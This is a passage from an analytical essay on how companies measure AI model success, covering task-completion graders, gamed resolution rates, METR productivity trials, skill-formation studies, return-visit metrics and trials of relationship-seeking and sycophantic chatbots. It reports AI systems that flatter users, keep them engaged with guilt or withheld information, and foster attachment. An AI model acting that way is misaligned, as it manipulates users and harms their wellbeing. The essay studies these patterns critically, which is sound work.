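These figures overstate how well the grader would do in ordinary use, because they exclude every pair that either the model or the humans called a tie. Even on the easier pairs that remained, the combined score disagreed with the annotators on more than one in six. The low figure for TCR may be partly an artefact, since the annotators were choosing the better reply, not grading tool use.

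None of the four scores measures whether the shopper found the lamp in the photo. Content quality comes closest, because it includes whether the reply addressed what the user wanted. When Alibaba tested the improved assistant with about 80,000 daily users, reading time, return visits and the number of people who tapped a product or asked a follow-up question all rose, but it did not measure task completion there either. A follow-up question can mean that the user was interested or that the first answer missed the point.

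Repeat requests can be a good sign of failure if a company looks for them. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) review their own trials of Google Home smart speakers with older adults who had mild cognitive impairment. They had at first treated more interactions as a sign of more success. However, in a trial of medication reminders with seven patients and their carers, about 38% of the interactions came from breakdowns, in which people repeated themselves, rephrased, or asked why the speaker was reminding them. Those speakers worked from fixed commands, and today's assistants misunderstand people less often, but a company that treats more messages as more success would make the same mistake.

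The absence of a repeat request is weaker evidence. One user in these trials mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary, asked for gift ideas and got the reply "I don't know how to help with that". Someone who hears that has little reason to ask again, and after seven days without a repeat request, the original would count as resolved.

### When silence counts as a resolution

In customer service, this error can be worth a lot of money, especially if the bot's supplier charges for each resolved case. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers write to a bot, and both count a case as resolved if the customer neither reaches a human agent nor writes again within three days. The first bot solves 600 problems and hands the other 400 customers to staff, for a resolution rate of 60%. The second solves only 500, but it hides the option of talking to a person behind several menus. Because 300 of the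 customers it fails give up, its resolution rate is 80%.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If the second company runs A/B tests on where to put the "talk to a person" button and always keeps the version with the most resolutions, the button will gradually disappear from view. Ending chats after a few minutes without a reply would also improve the figures, as would shortening the three days to one.

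To get an accurate number, a company could ask a random sample of the silent customers whether their problem was solved. It could also count phone calls and emails from the same customer as repeat requests, or check the outcome directly where it has the records, such as whether the refund arrived.

### How long it took

People can be badly wrong about how long a task takes, even though time to completion seems more objective than success. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools.

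The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At those averages, a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it and felt like 1 hour and 36 minutes. The programmers' impression contradicted the hours they had logged themselves for each task. Economics experts had also predicted a saving, of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

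The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals for the change in task time (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%) include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part, so the trial lost many of the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The gap between how fast the work felt and how fast it was is still a reason not to rely on users' estimates of time saved.

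Task time was also hard to measure in the follow-up, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. The time from request to result used to be nearly the same as the time the user spent on the task. An agent that runs for three hours overnight is slow by the first measure but takes almost none of the user's time.

AI may increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's explanation is that AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that they would never have built if it took a week. These are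 self-reports, which the 2025 trial gave reason to doubt, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that time saved per task can overstate an assistant's value.

If assistants save time, we might see it in what people do with the rest of their day. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on the home computers of 42,886 American households in 2022 and 2024. Someone who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites, so comparing households that used it with those that didn't would not isolate its effect. Households that had spent more time in 2021 on sites whose work ChatGPT can do, such as reference and homework sites, were more likely to take it up later. The researchers therefore used only the differences in uptake that this earlier browsing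 predicted.

Researchers estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied time on leisure sites by about 4.5 but did not change the total time spent on productive tasks, counting time in ChatGPT. They conclude that it made productive tasks at home, such as studying or job hunting, roughly twice as efficient, and that people spent the saved time on leisure.

The direction of the effect on leisure browsing is more believable than its size. A household with exposure one standard deviation higher was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. The figure of 4.5 attributes that entire 4% to the extra 2.5% of households that adopted ChatGPT. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.1 to 18 times. For productive time, the statistics are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to more than a doubling,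 so "unchanged" means only that the researchers could not detect a change.

It is also unclear where the extra leisure time came from. Productive browsing did not fall and total browsing rose, so much of the extra leisure must have replaced time on phones or away from screens, which the data don't cover. The researchers also couldn't see what households got done, so they had to infer efficiency from a model of how people divide their time. Still, the study raises the possibility that the main benefit of a fast assistant shows up on other companies' websites, where its maker can't log it.

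### What the four assistants would score

Suppose a company could detect completion perfectly. It would still struggle to rank the four invented assistants.

| Assistant | Problems brought to it | Completion rate | Minutes of use until solved | Minutes of use until the user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonger | 10 | 100% | 3 | 13 |
| Slow solver | 10 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| Fast solver | 10 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
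| Teacher | 4 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

Completion rate can't distinguish between these assistants. Time to completion clearly identifies the slow solver, but it rates the prolonger as highly as the fast solver, because the prolonger solves the problem quickly and wastes the user's time afterwards. It also makes the teacher look worse than the prolonger.

A company that can't tell when the problem was solved might measure the time until the user leaves. The prolonger then ranks last, as it should, but so would an assistant whose users stay for ten minutes to ask good questions about the solution. The table excludes the prolonger's 10 extra visits because they involve no problem to solve.

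Kohavi and colleagues wrote that if they could identify tasks, they would try to raise the number of tasks per user. By that standard the teacher would score lowest, with 4 tasks against 10 for each of the others, and would get no credit for the 6 its user now handles alone. The prolonger might score 20 if a generous grader counted each extra chat as a completed task.

### Finished work and retained skill

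The teacher's missing credit matters more if assistants affect what people can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes a task's output, which is all that completion measures, from the change in a person's unaided ability, K₁ − K₀. K₀ is what the person can do without the tool at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use.

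Task completion and learning can move in opposite directions. In one trial that Fan reviews, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students maths problems to practise on. Compared with students who had no AI, those with a plain GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. A company that saw only the practice sessions would have counted both tutors as successes.

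Speed can mislead in the same way. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in an average of 5.9 minutes, while those without it took 11.4. The students with AI scored lower on a quiz about the work, straight afterwards and 48 hours later. By then, 12 of the 29 students with AI could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26 without it.

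Larger experiments also found a loss, although its size is uncertain. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 12 fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it without warning for three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had never had it.

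But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying the assistant's answers. This left more weak solvers in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the assistant again did worse after it was removed.

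Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who didn't use it solved 89%. People chose their own approach, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, but the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

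These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came right after, so the experiments can't show a lasting loss of skill. The participants were earning a few dollars, with no penalty for wrong answers, and many may have had no wish to get better at fractions. By the test of reflection described earlier, someone who doesn't want a skill loses nothing important by not practising it.

Performance with an assistant is also a poor guide to performance without one. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on performance during that period overestimated how well those who had used the AI would do afterwards. Without it, they also did worse than those who had not asked for help. Again, people chose whether to ask.

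Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may explain part of the early gain.

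*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the benefit of AI carried over to follow-up questions people answered without it, and that prior AI use did no detectable harm. But those questions were about the task people had just finished with AI, so they don't test whether someone could do a new task alone.

Fan argues that the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In another trial in the review, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while the AI evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Fan's explanation fits most of the evidence, including the difference between GPT-4's answers and its hints. It remains unproven because the experiments could assign people a type of assistant but not a way of thinking.

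Outside experiments, task completion can rise while knowledge falls. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that ChatGPT could easily answer with problems it could not. After ChatGPT's release, students became less likely to answer the first kind correctly on later supervised tests, relative to the second kind. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the first kind, relative to the second, rose by 85%. Cheating with AI explains both trends much better than a change in teaching or in the students, which should have moved results on both kinds of test in the same direction.

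*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) provides a similar check from competitive programming. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Two programmers can submit equally good work on Codeforces even if one used AI to practise more effectively and the other used it to avoid practising. The pattern of who qualified for the supervised contests was consistent with their admitting the first kind of programmer and screening out the second. The study is observational, so other differences between the programmers may have contributed.

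Most assistants are used in settings that don't test what users can do alone. None of the studies of general-purpose assistants in Fan's review had linked individual use to later unaided ability on any meaningful scale. Fan proposes that companies link the usage records of consenting users to tests those users take without the assistant, while randomly varying whether it offers answers, hints or feedback. With such tests, a company could credit the teacher for the six problems its user solved alone.

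## Return visits as a sign of confidence

Testing what users can do alone is slow and expensive. A company might therefore ask whether its users already run a test of their own each time they decide whether to come back. OpenAI reasons this way when it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. People decide to come back while they are away from the product, so nothing on the screen is holding them.
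2. By then they know how the last answer turned out.
3. They could have gone to a rival assistant, a search engine or a colleague, or done the job themselves.

If all three are true, people who return must expect the assistant to help, most likely because it helped before. This argument is better than the one for time spent, because a chatbot can keep someone talking for another minute by hinting at one more thing, but that person can still stay away the next day.

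Web search provides some evidence that return visits are a sign of confidence. In *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*, Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues studied the time between a user's sessions, on the theory that satisfied users come back sooner. They applied this measure to 21 search engine experiments, and in 14 its verdict matched that of experts who had reviewed a wide range of other metrics. If the only possible verdicts were "better" and "worse", coin flips would match at least that many about 9% of the time, so the support is modest.

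### Notifications and habit

Notifications undermine the first premise, because they reach users who are away from the product. If a company A/B tests a daily reminder, sessions per user may well go up in the group that receives it, even though both groups get the same answers. The company can partly correct for this by excluding visits that begin with a tap on a notification.

Prompts to return are harder to correct for when they occur inside the conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for finding undesirable behaviour in assistants, lists several, including holding back information for later, leaving a topic open with a line such as "We should talk about this next time", and making the user feel guilty for having been away. It also lists asking the user to try something and report back, which a good physiotherapist does too. The list is a guide for graders and doesn't measure how well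 these prompts work.

Habit can bring people back without any prompt. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to use a companion chatbot and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked both groups whether they had gone back. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 word-game players (62%) had returned to the games and 14 chatbot users (22%) had returned to the chatbot, six of whom were still using it.

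The researchers concluded that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who seek out a companion may get more attached than people who are assigned one. The study also casts doubt on return visits as a measure of quality. Almost three times as many people returned to the word games as to the chatbot, even though word games don't solve problems for the people who play them.

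Frequent returns may even be a sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests, from behaviour reported by young adults, that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. OpenAI would count the same rise in visits as a sign of usefulness. A standard questionnaire may not distinguish dependence from usefulness, because the study also found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own sense of being dependent.

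### Results the user can't check

The second premise is true of a recipe, because the cook eats the result. It is much weaker for advice on choosing a pension, where the user may not find out for 20 years whether the advice was good. Until then, they may come back because it sounded sensible.

People can also misjudge results they see every day. The programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models. Even when AI was allowed, they could work without it if they didn't expect it to help. Any programmers who returned to the tools because they seemed to save time were mistaken about that benefit.

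By the time of METR's follow-up, some programmers were very reluctant to give up AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it, and another told METR that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Their reluctance may well have been justified, since METR thinks the newer tools likely do save time. But programmers will keep coming back whether AI speeds them up or only makes them feel faster.

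### The cost of leaving

The third premise requires more than the existence of rivals, because switching to one takes effort. Suppose an assistant is worth 10 points a month to its user, and a rival would be worth 12. Switching would take effort equal to 15 points, because the user would have to explain again all the projects and preferences the old assistant has stored. Over six months, the user would gain 12 points from the better assistant but lose 15 by switching, so they stay. The old assistant could fall to 9.5 points a month before switching became worthwhile.

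Stored memory makes return visits hard to interpret, since it can both improve the answers and make it harder to switch to another assistant. If return visits go up after a company adds memory, either effect could be the cause. People may also use the assistant that came with their phone because it is one button away, without having compared it with any others.

Return visits are better evidence of confidence where switching is easy, as it is on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis of OpenRouter data by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that a model's earliest users can stay longer than later ones because they had a need that no earlier model had met. It argues that many later users were only experimenting or already had what they needed elsewhere.

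That is an investor's interpretation. Early users have also had the most time to build software around a model, which would make them slower to leave. Under either explanation, later groups of new users can have lower retention even if the model hasn't gotten worse.

### What the timing of visits can reveal

The timing of people's visits might show whether impulse brings them back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who work at Meta, turned this idea into a mathematical model in *System-2 Recommenders*, with feeds of recommended content in mind. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they divide the user into an impulsive side, System 1, and a thoughtful side, System 2. Kleinberg's users either visit or stay away altogether, but in this model how often users visit depends on what they saw on earlier visits.

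Visits follow a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time t, called the intensity, is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over all the user's earlier visits, and t′ is the time of each one. The other symbols are:

- μ, the base rate, is how often the user would visit regardless of past visits.
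- α₁ is the average number of extra visits that an earlier visit directly sets off because its content was gripping.
- α₂ is the number it sets off because its content was useful.
- β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these two effects fade.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that gripping content makes people want more for a short time before they get bored, while useful content keeps bringing them back for longer.

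α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. Each item has a list of numbers describing its features, and each user has two lists of the same kind, one for what grips them and one for what they find useful. The closer the average item in a session is to one of the user's lists, the higher the matching α, up to a limit of 0.5.

For a small example, take the values that Agarwal and colleagues used in their main tests, μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and let the unit of time be a day. Suppose a gripping session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has the reverse. Each sets off half an extra visit on average. If the user has no other recent visits, the expected rate of visits per day is:

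| Time since the session | After a gripping session | After a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 6 hours | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 12 hours | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2 days | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The useful session overtakes the gripping one in prompting extra visits after about 11 hours. About 30% of the extra visits it prompts come after the first day, compared with 9% for the gripping session.

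A company that only counts visits could not distinguish a user who has only gripping sessions from one who has only useful ones. The long-run rate in the model is μ/(1 − α₁ − α₂), which comes to 0.6 visits a day for both users, or 18 visits in a 30-day month. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase its daily active users by serving content gripping enough to keep bringing people back.

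To separate the two effects, the company starts from what it knows, which is when each user visited and what they saw. It then looks for the values of μ, the fading speeds and the user's two lists that make the recorded visits most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough visits the estimates will settle on the true values, under several conditions:

- The two effects fade at different speeds.
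- The company already has an accurate numerical description of every item.
- The sessions are varied enough to cover every feature of the content, and for at least one stretch of time the content stays the same whenever the user arrives.
- What the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before.

An assistant would usually break the condition about earlier visits. If its last answer failed, the user may return within the hour to ask about the failure, so both the timing and the content of the new visit depend on the previous one. An assistant with memory also adapts its replies to past conversations.

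Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on visits by a simulated user who behaved exactly as the model specifies. The estimates improved with more visits and with a wider gap between the two fading speeds. When the speeds were equal, the method could not reliably separate what the user found useful from what gripped them. When the speeds were far apart, choosing items by their estimated usefulness gave the user the highest possible utility, while choosing them by usefulness and grip combined gave about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

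These tests confirm that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show whether people do. The test of different fading speeds also used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, more than a million visits by one user, which would take someone who opened an assistant ten times a day about 280 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave very similarly, which is reasonable if the company can identify them. They also expect the method to be a better guide than engagement even where the model is only roughly right, because other research has found that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together.

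### Attachment that lasts

The method can separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but it only assumes that the slow effect is usefulness. Suppose a lonely user has an affectionate conversation with a chatbot and misses it for days. If that longing fades at the same speed as the benefit of good advice, the method will count the affection as useful, and a company that trusted the result would make its chatbot more affectionate. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

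Use of companion chatbots can last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. Of the 439 people who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. This is a correlation, and people whose lives are getting worse may be the ones who keep using a companion chatbot. But in the model, their return visits would count as evidence that the chatbot was useful to them.

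### Three kinds of return

A company may learn more by asking what people come back for. Returning with a new problem is the best sign of confidence, because the user has seen the assistant's earlier work and is willing to trust it again. Returning with the same problem suggests the last answer failed. Someone who returns with no problem to solve may enjoy the conversation, or may be acting out of habit or loneliness.

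Chakraborty and colleagues found that people tend to return to a search engine sooner after sessions with more queries and more clicks. At Bing, extra queries within a session were usually a bad sign, so some of these quick returns may have been people trying again. Others may have come from heavy users, who search a lot and return often. A measure that rewards quick returns would count both groups as satisfied.

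Agarwal's model would classify a quick return after a failed answer as impulse, not as a sign of usefulness, but it would misclassify returns after failures that take longer to discover. If a landlord rejects a letter two weeks after the assistant wrote it, the user's next visit comes late enough to be counted as a sign that the advice was good.

The visits to the four invented assistants divide up as follows:

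| Assistant | Visits per month | With a new problem | With the same problem | With no problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonger | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow solver | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast solver | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the company counts only visits with a new problem, the prolonger and the slow solver no longer beat the fast solver. All three tie at 10 visits, and the teacher still comes last.

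Real visits are harder to sort. A student who discusses the same thesis with an assistant every day for a month may be stuck or making good progress one chapter at a time. A language model could compare each conversation with the previous ones and look for complaints or repeated questions, but it would make some of the same mistakes as when it grades task completion.

### When success ends the visits

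The teacher's low score has a simple explanation. Let c be the share of users whom a product helps, r₁ the share of those people who come back, and r₀ the share of everyone else who comes back. Then:

Retention = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₀

If r₁ and r₀ stay the same, helping more people raises retention only when r₁ is larger than r₀, that is, when the people the product helped are more likely to return than the people it didn't. This is very likely true for recipes. Someone whose dinner turned out well will probably come back for another recipe, and someone who had to throw it away will look elsewhere.

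A better product can get fewer return visits if it cures the complaint that brought people to it. For example, two versions of an insomnia app might each have 1,000 users. A month later, 10% of the users who now sleep well still open the app, compared with 50% of those who still sleep badly. The better version cures 600 people and keeps 260 users (60 cured and 200 not). The worse version cures 200 and keeps 420 (20 cured and 400 not). The worse version would win an A/B test judged by retention, 42% to 26%, although it cured only a third as many people.

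Agarwal's model has a stronger form of the same problem. Because α₁ and α₂ can't be negative, a visit can't lower the rate of later visits. A lesson that removes the need for six visits a month could therefore never score better than a useless one.

A general assistant is less likely than an insomnia app to lose users by helping them, because they can bring it other problems. Someone who has started to sleep well may come back for help with a tax return, partly because the advice on sleep was good. The teacher's user might likewise bring harder problems in place of the six they can now handle. If they brought six of those a month, the teacher would get as many return visits as the fast solver. Whether good teaching lowers retention therefore depends on how quickly people find new things to ask.

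### How ChatGPT use grows over time

If a good assistant wins people's confidence, they should bring it more kinds of problems over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), part of its Signals series of usage data, reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of tasks.

The figures come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that adults opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. Only people who signed up by about the beginning of December had been users for six months by 31 May. OpenAI compares the number of messages each user sent in the latest 28 days with the number in their first 28 days. It counts the kinds of task using a classifier that sorts the messages into 53 categories. It leaves out banned users and people who sent no messages in their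 first 28 days.

The doubling in kinds of task is less impressive than it sounds, because the count is cumulative. Someone who tried four kinds of task in the first month and four others once each over the next five months has doubled their count, even if they now use ChatGPT for only one of the eight. Counting the kinds of task people did in the latest 28 days would give better evidence of growing confidence.

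OpenAI's notes do not explain how it treats people who leave, and this affects the growth in messages. Suppose 100 people each send four messages a day at first, and six months later half have quit and the other half send six a day. Among those who remain, messages are up 50%, the same as OpenAI's figure. But if those who quit are counted as sending zero, the average has fallen from four to three, a drop of 25%. OpenAI's 50% is a strong result if it includes the people who quit as zeros, but otherwise it describes only people who liked ChatGPT enough to stay.

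*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, has a similar weakness. It grouped users by when they signed up and found that daily messages per weekly active user rose over time in every group. The researchers attribute this to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses. But people who leave no longer count as weekly active users, so the average can rise even if nobody sends more messages. If 50 people send two messages a day and 50 send eight, the average is five. If 45 of the light users leave, it rises to about 7.5.

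Chatterji and colleagues also report the total number of messages from the earliest group of users, which is better evidence. It declined somewhat in 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by the summer of 2025 was higher than ever. Nobody can join this group later, so the people who stayed must have increased their use enough to more than replace the messages lost when others left. Drop-out therefore can't be the whole explanation. We still can't tell how many stayed, since the total would also have risen if only a quarter of the original users remained and each sent five times as many messages.

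People can send more messages because they trust the assistant more or because their earlier attempts failed. They may also have used it more because the models improved, even if they had learned nothing new about using them. Neither analysis links a user's growing activity to whether their problems were getting solved.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, as updated in October 2026, gives no retention figures, though OpenAI has the records to calculate them. It covers what people use ChatGPT for, where they live and how old they are. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it misses many of the people who return for work. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* argues that ChatGPT's retention is probably quite low, with many users coming and going within a month, but this is an analyst's inference. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the share of each sign-up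 group still active after six months. Someone would still have to ask the others whether they had lost confidence in ChatGPT or no longer needed it.

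## Return visits that come from attachment

Even complete retention figures would not show why people come back. Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, which is how pleasant an experience is, from wanting, which is the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, because we tend to return to what we enjoyed, but a long-time smoker may still crave cigarettes while enjoying hardly any of them.

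Return visits measure how much people want to use an assistant. They are also a fair guide to how much people like it if wanting and liking rise and fall together. If they don't, visits can increase while people enjoy the assistant less and less, and the company will see only the increase in visits.

Wanting something without liking it isn't always a problem. Few people enjoy physiotherapy exercises, and those who keep going do so because their knee is getting better. A company therefore also needs to know whether return visits help the user before it can interpret them.

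### A month with a friendlier model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking, wanting and benefit in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

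The researchers wanted versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that differed in little except how much they acted as if they wanted to befriend the user. They used a steering vector rather than instructions such as "be warm", because a user can often undo such instructions by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers computed from about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector at a particular layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

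The researchers set the dose by multiplying the list by a number, λ. At λ = −1 the model is cold and formal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at +1 it jokes, says it has feelings and expresses personal interest in the user. Each participant talked to a model at the same dose throughout (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

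The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with people who used the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Advantage did not change significantly |
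| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Feeling fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after the month |

The friendly versions' advantage in engagement shrank over the month. Their scores fell by about 3 points as people got slightly bored with them, and the cold versions' scores rose by about as much as people came to like them more. An A/B test that ended after one session would have made the lasting appeal of friendliness look almost three times as large as it was.

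Sadness is the researchers' main measure of wanting. Most of its rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose both access to the model and some easy paid work. Losing the work may explain part of the rise, but not the difference between the groups, because the researchers paid everyone at the same rate.

The friendly versions did not detectably improve participants' mental health or social lives. The difference in emotional health, which combined well-being, anxiety and depression, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out a large average effect within a month. The friendly versions did improve people's mood by 2.5 points straight after a chat, but that effect faded as well. So most participants who wanted more of them were not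 benefiting as a physiotherapy patient does when their knee is improving.

People who spent the month discussing emotional topics also ended it with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who had debated policy. They did no worse than people who had only a single session, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

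The separation of liking and wanting was partial. The friendly versions were still 4 points more engaging at the end, so a company that compared them with the cold ones in the fourth week would have found that people both liked them more and missed them more. What separated was the direction of change. Kirk and colleagues also estimated these trends for each participant:

| Liking over the month | Sadness at the end of each week | Share of participants |
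|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

If people visit more when they want the AI more, a company would see more visits from the first two groups, which make up 68% of participants. A third of those people enjoyed the AI less over time, and the company could not identify them from a log of visits.

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23% as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed emotions with a friendly version to people who discussed politics with a cold one. The classification is crude because it uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell by one point counts the same as someone who came to find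 the conversations tedious.

### Moderate warmth and the goodbye test

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5). At λ = 1 people liked the model less and were less attached to it, perhaps because it is off-putting when a machine claims to have feelings and life experience. The researchers also scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased over that period. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

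A company that chose its assistant's personality by A/B test would therefore probably settle near the moderate dose, where attachment is also strongest. The problem would be harder to notice there than with an extreme personality, because a moderately warm assistant seems like good design.

People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but its memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Four weeks of short chats may not be enough for memory to become valuable.

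Because people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. Those who did were much sadder about the end of the conversations (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for those who didn't), so politeness alone doesn't explain their choice.

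However, the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth but was also raised at the coldest dose. The experiment therefore only partly supports what people said about their attachment. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but again the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

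None of these results measures voluntary return, because the researchers paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completed weeks, and told them when to turn up. Participants' only choice about coming back was whether to drop out, and they did so at similar rates whichever version they had. That is weak evidence against an effect on return, because the money gave everyone a reason to stay.

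### Flattery and the intention to return

Attachment took weeks to build in these trials, but flattery can make people more willing to return after one conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes in which people on Reddit had judged the user to be in the wrong.

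The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

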